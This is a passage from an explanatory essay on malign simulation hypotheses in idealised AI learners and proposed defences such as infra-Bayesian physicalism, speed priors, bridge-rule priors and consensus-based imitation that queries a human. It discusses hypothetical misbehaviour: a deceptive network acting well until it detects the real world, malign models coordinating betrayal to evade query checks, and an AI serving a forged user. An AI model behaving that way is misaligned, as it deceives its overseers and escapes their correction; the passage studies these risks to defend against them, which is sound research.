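2. They have a tight causal link, so that each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from compatible priors.
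5. They have similar utility functions. (Kosoy isn't sure that the theorem needs this one.)

Let Alice be the user and Bobcat the AI. Neither uses bridge rules, so differences in bridge rules can't lead them to different probabilities. Suppose Bobcat finds a simulation hypothesis plausible, and the simulation is detailed enough to fool it indefinitely. The simulation must then contain a detailed Alice, so Alice has to take the hypothesis seriously too.

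If the conjecture is true, the AI may not need a filter. Every hypothesis it ends up believing would contain the user, in the causal relationship that identifies her as the user. These hypotheses would differ from her beliefs only where the AI reasons better than she does. Simulators could appear only in hypotheses that she should also believe, and the AI would still be working for her in those.

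Kosoy admitted to Christiano that she had not yet stated or proved the theorem, and it was still a conjecture in her 2023 research agenda. Her 2025 revision of the theory addresses a different problem, the restriction on what an agent can prefer.

The conditions may also be hard to meet with a human user. Kosoy expects agreement only if both parties reason as physicalists, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that people aren't perfect physicalists, since they took many centuries to stop regarding human minds as special in nature. The second condition is difficult too, because an AI can watch its user's face and keyboard but can't see everything she thinks. If a simulation copied her exactly except for one wish she has never expressed, the AI would see the same things there as in reality. She might know that the altered wish isn't hers, but the AI would have no evidence of this.

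Another difficulty is that agents may never converge on the truth about their universe. Kosoy argues elsewhere that agents can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some mistakes, called traps, can't be undone. With enough computing power, an agent can learn what programs output, as long as running them has no important side effects. But if the only experiment that separates two physical hypotheses might kill everyone, Alice and Bobcat may never learn which is true. Whether they could still agree on the odds would then depend entirely on their priors.

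The fifth condition threatens to make the argument circular. The AI gets its utility function from whoever it takes to be its user. If it has identified her correctly, their utility functions match and the theorem applies, but then she no longer needs the theorem's protection. If the AI has adopted a forged agent's wishes instead, the functions don't match and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kosoy acknowledges that this could make the whole idea "a useless tautology".

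Kosoy hopes to resolve this circularity the way programs called FairBots do. They play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability, implies that both still find a proof and cooperate. Kosoy offers this only as a vague analogy. Until someone finds a similar argument for agreement, an AI that serves its user and an AI that serves a forged agent both seem to be consistent outcomes.

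Coarse simulations are a problem even if the fifth condition is unnecessary, because the argument for agreement relies on the simulation containing a detailed Alice. If it contains only a crude figure, the real Alice can rule out being in the simulation from her own experience, as Matolcsi's farmer can, but the AI can't. Letting coarse figures count as possible users might help the AI notice the right person, but Alice and the AI would still disagree about which world they were in.

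### Running a program or only containing its output

The physicalist defences all depend on the bridge transform to find the agents in a hypothesis. Soto objected that the transform may also find programs that nobody runs, if the world contains information about their outputs.

The mathematics in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* supports his reading. If a fact about programs is true under a hypothesis, the transform always treats the physical world as containing that fact. If one program's output follows from the outputs of others, the transform gives the same result whether the learner includes that program from the start or works out its output afterwards. Kosoy and Appel describe the transform as revealing "facts about computations", and warn that it is imprecise to say that programs simply run or don't run.

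Kosoy replied to Soto that a scream alone doesn't make a person, but she accepts that a program's internal workings don't affect whether it counts as one. A program that the learner knows is functionally equivalent to an uploaded human also counts as an uploaded human.

This makes it harder for simulators to conceal anyone. They can't hide the real user from the learner by computing her with an unusual program, because any method that produces all her outputs counts as running her. They also can't disguise themselves this way if their own outputs affect the simulated world. To keep the user out of the hypothesis, they have to avoid computing some of her outputs, as in a coarse simulation.

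The same feature could also make an agent appear where nobody runs it. Suppose a learner in the real world studies metacosmology closely enough to predict a particular simulator's answers to thousands of questions. Those answers are now in the learner's memory, so the transform might find the simulator in the real universe, and the learner could mistake the intended hypothesis for a malign one. Kosoy's reply about the scream suggests that rough estimates of what simulators want wouldn't be enough to cause this. As a further safeguard, PreDCA doesn't count agents as precursors if their existence depends on what the learner does.

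In the 2021 theory, the transform also can't rule out that a program is running, because a more detailed description of the same universe might always reveal something that depends on further programs. Kosoy told Filan that, for all a physicalist agent knows, structures smaller than quantum fields could encode large numbers of suffering humans. A learner can therefore never be certain that a hypothesis is free of simulators. This is a limited problem, because simulators who are missing from a hypothesis can't explain anything in it. A program that predicts their interference without describing them has to specify the interference itself, so it loses what made malign hypotheses short.

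### Other learners that include themselves

If physicalism helps, a Cartesian learner might discover it on its own, as one more hypothesis that explains its data. Kosoy and Appel see an obstacle, because a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the learner's own source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so its physicalist hypothesis would be infinitely long. Kosoy told Filan that a learner might avoid this if it had access to a separate computer that could run a short version of the learner, but that she was still a little confused about the question.

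She has also suggested that a Cartesian learner could adopt a hypothesis that is a physicalist reasoner, whose goal is to keep its own weight high by predicting well. She thinks people may do physics this way, which might explain why science took so long to develop. But this reasoner would be an agent with its own goal inside the learner, so even if the learner escaped the simulators, it might come under the reasoner's influence instead.

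*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent part of its world in a different sense. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so each hypothesis covers both the agent and its environment. The idealised version starts from a Solomonoff prior and uses reflective oracles, so its hypotheses can include other agents of the same kind. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even while other agents are learning about it. This removes much of the difficulty that Wentworth saw in worlds with more than one such learner.

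This design doesn't remove the bridge rule. The agent still judges hypotheses by how well they predict its own stream of observations and actions, so a program that runs a whole universe must still specify where in that universe the stream appears. Simulators can still save bits on that specification. Christiano had expected malign hypotheses to survive the move to reflective oracles, and nothing in this design suggests otherwise. The convergence result also covers only observations and actions, so it doesn't rule out an identification hijack.

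The design does affect which universes the agent finds likely. Meulemans and colleagues show that the prior favours universes containing similar agents, because the agents' programs compress well together, which shortens the universe's description. Simulators who reason much as the learner does would get some of this benefit, but so would other AI systems in the learner's real surroundings, so the net effect on the odds is unclear.

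The agent also follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would be the best news about the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. The agent could likewise treat its refusal to obey simulators as evidence that they had predicted the refusal and never ran the simulation. That would support ignoring threats, but similar reasoning could lead the agent to accept bargains it finds attractive from simulators.

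## Defences that change the prior or require hypotheses to agree

PreDCA and physicalism both depend on a new theory of what a hypothesis is. Some proposals instead keep the Cartesian learner and adjust its prior, or have it query a human when its hypotheses disagree. Others try to stop it from modelling distant minds at all.

### Penalising computing time

Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior penalises running time as well as length. In one simple version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has the weight

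2^(−ℓ) / t = 2^(−(ℓ + log₂ t))

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Designers could also set a hard time limit and ignore any program that exceeds it.

A malign program has to compute the simulators' whole universe, even though the machines that simulate the learner may be a tiny part of it. If that makes the program a million times slower than the intended hypothesis, the penalty is about 20 bits. The odds in the toy pair then go from 1,024 to 1 for the malign hypothesis to about 1,024 to 1 against it.

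But the penalty is only logarithmic, so the malign program would have to be about 10^30 times slower to cancel a 100-bit lead. It may not be slower. The intended hypothesis computes our entire universe from its beginning, although the camera records almost none of it. Simulators need to compute only what the learner observes. If their own universe is small and life appears there early, their program could finish first, and the speed prior would favour it.

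A hard limit may exclude the intended hypothesis along with the malign ones, which was also the objection to cut-off induction. Christiano made a related point to Kosoy in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021). He expects the simplest good predictor that fits on a given computer to identify which aspects of reality matter for its predictions and focus on those, but he doesn't conclude that reality itself works that way. Kosoy answered that the learner should end up with an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which models the parts of reality it can compute and leaves the rest open.

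If a value learner penalises hypotheses for computation time, the user's brain may be among the parts that take too long to simulate in detail. Each surviving hypothesis might then contain only a rough sketch of her, like the coarse simulation that worried Kosoy in PreDCA. The penalty also gives simulators a reason to leave out everything about the user that the camera doesn't record.

Where the penalty does work against simulators, it reduces their weight in both kinds of hijack. In an identification hijack, though, it does so only once, so a malign program that stays a million times slower is penalised by 20 bits however long the learner watches.

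### Reasoning about simulators without running them

A time penalty hardly affects Kosoy's version of the threat, in which the learner reasons about simulators without running their universe. She thinks the threat can therefore extend to learners with speed priors, and even to neural networks, if they are powerful enough and Cartesian.

Christiano doubts that the problem will matter in realistic cases, but he assumes a learner that isn't far weaker than the agents in its own prior. He calls this standard epistemic competitiveness and described it in the comments on Cohen's post. If someone inside a hypothesis notices a way to improve the learner's prior, the learner should be able to notice it too. For example, simulators may realise that certain decisions matter more than others and simulate only those. A competitive learner would realise the same thing and give more weight to its decisions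 in those situations.

In the toy table, aiming at important decisions saved the simulators 190 bits and brought their total down to 290. If the learner gave the intended hypothesis the same saving, that hypothesis would fall from 300 bits to 110. The malign hypothesis would then be 180 bits longer, which is the full number of bits needed to specify the simulators' universe and output channel.

Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. Kosoy had argued that one should be possible, because a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program that keeps track of two possibilities, its own universe and the one it is attacking. Christiano replied that a malign program has to consider only a short list of possibilities, whereas the learner needs a range broad enough to include the truth. Kosoy answered that the learner doesn't have to find every hypothesis as long as it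 finds the true one. She hoped that whenever a learner finds a hypothesis that itself finds a second hypothesis, the learner finds the second one too, but she didn't know how to prove this.

Christiano and Kosoy agree more than their predictions suggest. Christiano's confidence depends on designers building a learner that can match the reasoning of any mind it considers, and Kosoy hopes for algorithms that come close to this. Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced learners that imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and that stories in which a subroutine hijacks such a learner are implausible.

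### Paying for the bridge rule in advance

Kosoy initially suggested in the same discussion that malign hypotheses could greatly outweigh the intended one only if people were living in a malign simulation. She withdrew this after Christiano replied. She agreed that a simulation hypothesis can explain why the AI is in a situation suited to an attack, and so save many bits on the bridge rule.

She then sketched a prior meant to remove that saving. It builds each hypothesis in four steps:

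1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior, to play the part of physics.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values.
3. Build a finite automaton with n states and a random transition table. (An automaton of this kind is a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads its input.)
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton to get the learner's observations.

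The idea is that physics has a short description but may take a long time to compute, while a bridge rule is quick to compute but may have a long description. This prior allows for a long bridge rule from the start, so simulators should gain little by offering a shorter one. If it works, it reduces the weight of malign hypotheses in both prediction and identification hijacks.

A commenter worried about giant universes that run every possible computation, because the bridge rule could then use its budget to pick out any one of them. Kosoy answered that the prior would make this very improbable. Picking out a program of n bits requires a particular automaton with roughly n states. If the random automaton has m states, and m is much larger than n, the chance that it contains the right one is about m^(−n), far below the 2^(−n) that an ordinary simplicity prior would give the program.

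By the same estimate, automata with fewer required states turn up more often, so simulators whose channel needs a simpler machine than the robot's camera would seem to keep some of their advantage. Kosoy thought it was possible to prove that two agents with this prior and similar information about the same universe would reach similar beliefs, but she didn't prove it.

Christiano found the whole approach frightening. A universal prior is predictably wrong about more than bridge rules, and he felt that an attacker could exploit any error the designers failed to fix. Kosoy thought most such errors would be harmless. If a prior is biased towards a certain type of universe, the attackers it favours come from universes of that type and will tend to share the bias. They will then aim at learners in similar universes, which makes them less competitive against the true hypothesis about our universe.

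### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

Designers could also leave the prior alone and change what the learner does when its hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked this out for an AI that imitates a human demonstrator. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. At each step it does the following:

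1. It ranks the models by posterior weight, based on the actions it has seen the demonstrator choose.
2. It keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it.
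4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose the top set has two models. One gives "turn left" a probability of 0.7 and "turn right" 0.3, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If one model gives a probability of 1 to the demonstrator opening a valve and the other gives it 0, the imitator always asks.

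Asking the demonstrator whenever the top models disagree blocks a prediction hijack, as long as the true model is in the top set. Malign models may predict perfectly for years and then, at a critical moment, all predict that the demonstrator would hand over the factory. The true model gives that action a low probability, so the imitator asks the demonstrator. The demonstrator keeps the factory, and the malign models lose their weight. Queries can become rare without making the imitator vulnerable, because any attempted hijack creates a disagreement, which triggers a query.

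The true model also limits how much more likely the imitator can make any action. The imitator never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, and whenever it asks, the demonstrator chooses. An action's total probability at any one step is therefore at most twice what it would be under the demonstrator alone. These factors can multiply over many steps, but Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of events over whole histories. As an event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, the bound does too, but very slowly.

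Write w for the true model's prior weight. The probability that it stays in the top set forever is at least

1 − α/w

This holds because, in Bayesian learning, the expected value of 1 divided by the true model's weight never rises. This quantity is positive and starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. If w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, the true model stays in the set with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

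Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses what sort of restaurant to recommend to three fussy clients. A client quits if they see strong evidence that the recommendations no longer suit them. The imitator started with about half a million models and an α of 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit.

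The proven limit on queries is much weaker. If q is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of available actions. The sum is finite, so queries must become rarer, though they may never stop. For the travel agency, with equal prior weights, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could reduce the dependence on α.

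### What the guarantee assumes

The demonstrator's true policy has to be among the models. Cohen and colleagues say this is infeasible in many realistic settings, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. The designers also need to set α well below the true model's prior weight, which they don't know. The results about histories also assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Kosoy pointed out that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are different physical events, and an attacker might exploit the difference.

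A commenter on Cohen's post gave an example of what can happen if α is too large. Ten billion models have equal prior weight, and all but one are malign. The malign models predict the demonstrator perfectly until she is distracted, and then all predict the action that kills her. If α is one in 10,000, the top set has room for only 10,000 of the tied models, so the true one is almost certainly missing. Because the top models agree, the imitator kills the demonstrator without querying her. Later queries get no response, so the imitator gradually discards every model that predicted she would do something, leaving only models which imply that her policy had always been to get herself killed.

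If α is below one in ten billion, the top set includes all the models. The true model is therefore in the set and disagrees about the fatal action, so the imitator asks the human.

A neural network doesn't keep a ranked list of models, so designers might train several networks and act only when the networks agree. A reader objected that networks trained the same way could make the same mistakes. Cohen accepted this and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly.

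Kosoy suggested training a predictor in many invented worlds, where it would learn to ask for help unless it was confident. Hubinger replied that a deceptive network could behave well until it found evidence that it was in the real world, such as the factors of a number known to be too hard for current computers to factor. Kosoy answered that no such evidence would exist if the real world were a typical draw from the same prior as the invented ones. Hubinger doubted that any competitive system could meet that condition.

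### The 30-bit calculation and the number of questions

A consensus rule can work even when malign hypotheses hold most of the weight, provided the intended hypothesis has enough weight to stay in the top set. Suppose the intended hypothesis has one billionth of the weight, or about 2^(−30), and malign hypotheses hold the rest. It is then about 30 bits behind them combined, and α can be no higher than one billionth if the top set is to include it. If the gap is 40 bits, the intended hypothesis has only about a trillionth of the weight, and the same α would exclude it. For a 99 per cent chance that it never drops out, α has to be another hundred times smaller.

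Lowering α admits more models, and so more disagreements. Christiano described a hard case with N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. At each decision, a single model disagrees with all the others. On one unknown occasion the dissenter is the correct model and the majority's choice would be catastrophic, while on every other occasion the dissenter is a malign model raising a false alarm. The learner can't tell these occasions apart, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

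Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case, but thought the case was unrealistic. Cohen expected most wrong models to fail almost immediately, with each query eliminating a large share of them. The number of queries would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, and would then depend on the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's weight.

Kosoy, who calls such methods confidence thresholds, gave a rule with roughly this cost. It assumes deterministic models and two possible answers, 0 and 1. The designers need an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true one. The learner discards every hypothesis below δ at the start. In each round, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each answer. It gives an answer itself only if that answer leads by more than ε or no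 surviving hypothesis predicts the other one. Otherwise, it asks. Malign hypotheses can't create a lead of more than ε on their own, and the number of questions is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

In the toy pair, ε is 2^(−290) and δ is 2^(−300), so the ratio ε/δ is 1,024 and the learner asks about 290 + 1,024 questions, or roughly 1,300. With a 30-bit gap it would ask about a billion, and a person who answered one every second would need more than 30 years. Christiano expected the number of questions to depend on the square of the ratio if human answers are partly random, which would raise the total for even the toy pair to about a million.

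A 100-bit gap would make the method useless, because 2^100 questions at one per second would take about 4 × 10^22 years. Christiano thought such a gap quite possible. If the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion of their length. Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter, because a malign model has to compute the truth and also decide when to betray the learner. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for instance if it generates a long program and then runs it.

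They also disagreed about whether malign models would betray at different times. If the models all err at the same moment, one question to the human eliminates them all, so they can exhaust the human's patience only by erring at different moments. Cohen argued that no malign model has a reason to go first, because it would be discarded and only the others would benefit. Hubinger thought they might find a way to coordinate. Another commenter added that some might share enough goals to make the sacrifice worthwhile. Kosoy's formula allows for the worst case, in which each question eliminates only one hypothesis.

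A consensus rule may cause other problems even if it asks a manageable number of questions. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so the rule could multiply the computation needed by ε/δ. He also worried that all the well-behaved AI systems might stop to ask at the same moment, when stopping is itself dangerous.

### When the hypotheses disagree about whom to serve

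In an identification hijack, the malign and intended hypotheses make the same predictions, including about what the woman at the keyboard will do. A value learner that checks only whether its hypotheses' predictions agree will find no disagreement, so it will ask no questions and will work for the forged agent.

The imitator avoids this because it never searches for a user. The wiring determines who answers its queries, and a malign model can influence it only by mispredicting that person's actions. But a commenter noted that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers would be tempted to abandon it for anything more capable.

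A value learner that tries to do better than its user would have to apply the consensus rule to its choice of action. In the toy example, one action raised the user's utility from 0 to 1, and the other raised the forged agent's by 0.01. The two hypotheses recommend different actions, so the learner asks the user, who chooses the first action. This is the right result, but both hypotheses predicted her answer, so the odds remain 1,024 to 1 and the learner will face the same disagreement next time. Cohen's imitator asks less often over time because its models come to agree or are dropped, and neither happens here. The learner will act without asking only when the forged agent's wishes happen to match the user's.

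Designers could instead let the learner take any action that makes no candidate worse off than if the learner did nothing. The learner could then help the user, since this would not make the forged agent worse off. The user would also have a veto as long as the intended hypothesis stayed in the top set. This would be a large improvement, because the simulators could no longer use the learner against her. But they could still obstruct it with a forged agent that wanted everything left exactly as it is, which would veto every useful action. With a billion leading hypotheses, some candidate would probably object to almost anything. Ignoring small objections would give the learner more freedom but also let it override the real user in small matters, and Kosoy expects malign hypotheses to exploit any such margin.

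### Keeping the AI from thinking about distant minds

Yudkowsky's preferred remedy, proposed in Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, is for designers to work out how to build the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". The page lists several dangers besides the AI believing it is in a simulation. The AI might model a hostile superintelligence so well that the model escapes its control, or give in to blackmail from a mind it has only imagined. It might also create suffering by modelling an alien civilisation in enough detail for its members to be conscious.

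No known task requires a limited AI to think about such minds. But an advanced AI would have ordinary reasons to do so, such as trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. Its designers would have to remove those reasons and keep it from considering that question.

A commenter on the page found the danger of modelling a hostile mind unconvincing. They argued that it would arise only if imagining aliens were a better route to powerful AI than the developers' own work, which would require the developers' progress to be very slow. They also argued that an AI with that much computing power would be thinking about how to think. It would need a sound estimate of its own robustness anyway, and that estimate would cover this danger too. The commenter added that raising strange concerns on weak grounds could make people dismiss AI safety as crazy.

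The reply was that the danger applies to an AI that deliberately uses only part of its abilities. Such an AI might model a hostile mind that is smaller than itself but does not hold back in the same way. Thinking deeply about hostile superintelligences would then be risky even if the AI's developers had made rapid progress.

If a ban of this kind worked, it would stop both prediction and identification hijacks, because the learner would never form the idea of a simulator. It could work only in an AI whose thoughts have recognisable topics. The idealised learner just weighs programs, and nothing labels the programs that contain simulators.

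Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested a milder version to Kosoy. He would let the AI understand the idea of rebuilding its whole picture of the world based on arguments about why it exists, but train it to find doing so unpleasant. If such reasoning was also useful for some task, the AI would have mixed motives and would stop and ask a human. He thought this might not be enough for an eventual superintelligence but could be enough for an earlier AI that helps people build safer ones.

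This defence targets the step where the Holy One goes wrong. An AI that already wants to help El'Azar, and dislikes reconsidering who summoned it, has some protection against an identification hijack. The protection is weaker if its first world model was malign, since it then has nothing to rebuild.

Kosoy could imagine a way to train such an aversion, but said it wouldn't be trivial. Her warning about AIs that are safe only while they can't work out metacosmology applies here too. Byrnes doubted that programmers would have fine control over which hypotheses an AI considers, because in people these emerge from a complicated mix of learning and experience. Kosoy replied that programmers do have control, because they write the code and the code works better for some hypotheses than for others.

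### Using metacosmology to build an "atheist prior"

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes making the Holy One's metacosmology a real field of study. Besides asking which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life wants, researchers would estimate what resources its civilisations have and how they develop. They would then combine the results to estimate the probabilities of specific simulation hypotheses.

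In principle, designers could use the results to engineer what she calls an "atheist prior", one that excludes simulation hypotheses. Unlike a ban on certain thoughts, it would apply to the idealised learner too. It would work against both kinds of hijack, because it would remove malign hypotheses before the learner made any predictions or looked for its user.

Kosoy warns that building one might be very difficult in practice. The designers would need to know which hypotheses to exclude, and metacosmology would give them only broad statistics about civilisations nobody has observed. If they missed one unusual type of simulator, its hypotheses would keep their full weight and have fewer competing hypotheses. The designers could ask a more capable AI to do the research, but that AI would then have the knowledge that makes it vulnerable. Kosoy thinks the knowledge could be hazardous for people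 too, and that anyone who studies the subject should commit in advance to refusing blackmail from possible simulators.
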